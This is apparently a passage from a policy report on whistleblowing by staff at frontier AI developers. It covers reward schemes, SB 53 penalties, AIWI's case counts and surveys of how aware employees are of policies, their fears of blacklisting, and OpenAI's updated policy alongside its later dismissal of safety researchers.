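Rewards are harder to apply to AI. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps the 10% to 30% that US financial regulators pay. SB 53 offers no reward, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share of one penalty would be at most $300,000. A 15% risk of losing $2 million in equity would cancel that out. No existing reward scheme is aimed at AI safety, and a dangerous but legal training decision leads to no penalty to share.

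Most whistleblowers in the case studies acted at least partly on principle. AI researchers also have more bargaining power than most employees, and much more than a hospital billing clerk, because they have rare skills and rivals compete to hire them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt inside their own companies.

Staff may lose this advantage if they make a public accusation. Only a few companies train frontier models, and an employer that wants a talented researcher may not want one who has exposed a previous employer. AIWI followed what happened to six named whistleblowers in AI and technology. Three founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company concerned. Another won in court but cannot find a job. Six well-known people are too few to estimate the odds, but their experiences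 suggest that skilled staff can recover, though they may not return to their previous work.

Staff may be responding to these risks by hiding their names. AIWI counted 16 further cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised concerns about AI safety through journalists. That is a much higher rate of anonymity than in the 30 older cases, though AIWI was looking specifically for such disclosures.

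### What AI employees say about speaking up

Surveys can reach people who never reported anything. AIWI ran one of staff at frontier developers in 2025, sending links through its own contacts and later inviting responses publicly. Koch described the early results in The Cognitive Revolution interview:

- Of respondents whose companies said they had a whistleblowing policy, 55% did not know it existed.
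- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- About half had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something they saw was a serious risk.
- None were confident that the government would understand their concern or act on it.

Koch did not give the number of respondents, and people who know AIWI or already distrust their employer may have been more likely to answer. But one might expect AIWI's contacts to know more about whistleblowing than their colleagues, so the low awareness is fairly believable. It also fits research on other industries. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, write that employees are often unaware of regulators' programmes, doubt that officials will investigate, and fear retaliation.

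In AIWI's survey of AI staff, one respondent said it felt uncomfortable to ask about the company's whistleblowing procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them. AIWI also reports a former insider's claim that managers were automatically told who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. A company could quickly check whether this happens and stop it.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in meetings about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because raising it felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

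These figures are weaker evidence about frontier training than they appear. "AI workers" could include many people who have never seen a frontier model's training run, and a concern about accuracy might be as minor as an exaggerated sales claim. The answers do suggest that fear of being blacklisted is at least as common as fear of losing equity, and unemployment benefits and protected shares would not prevent blacklisting.

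Frontier developers have started to improve their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI expanded its policy in January 2026, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Nine months later, OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. According to Koch, one of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Employees who hear his account may give it more weight than the written policy.

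AIWI has designed a follow-up survey with Coventry University. It includes questions about small details that only someone inside these companies should know, to filter out impostors. Repeating the question about awareness would show whether staff have noticed the new policies.
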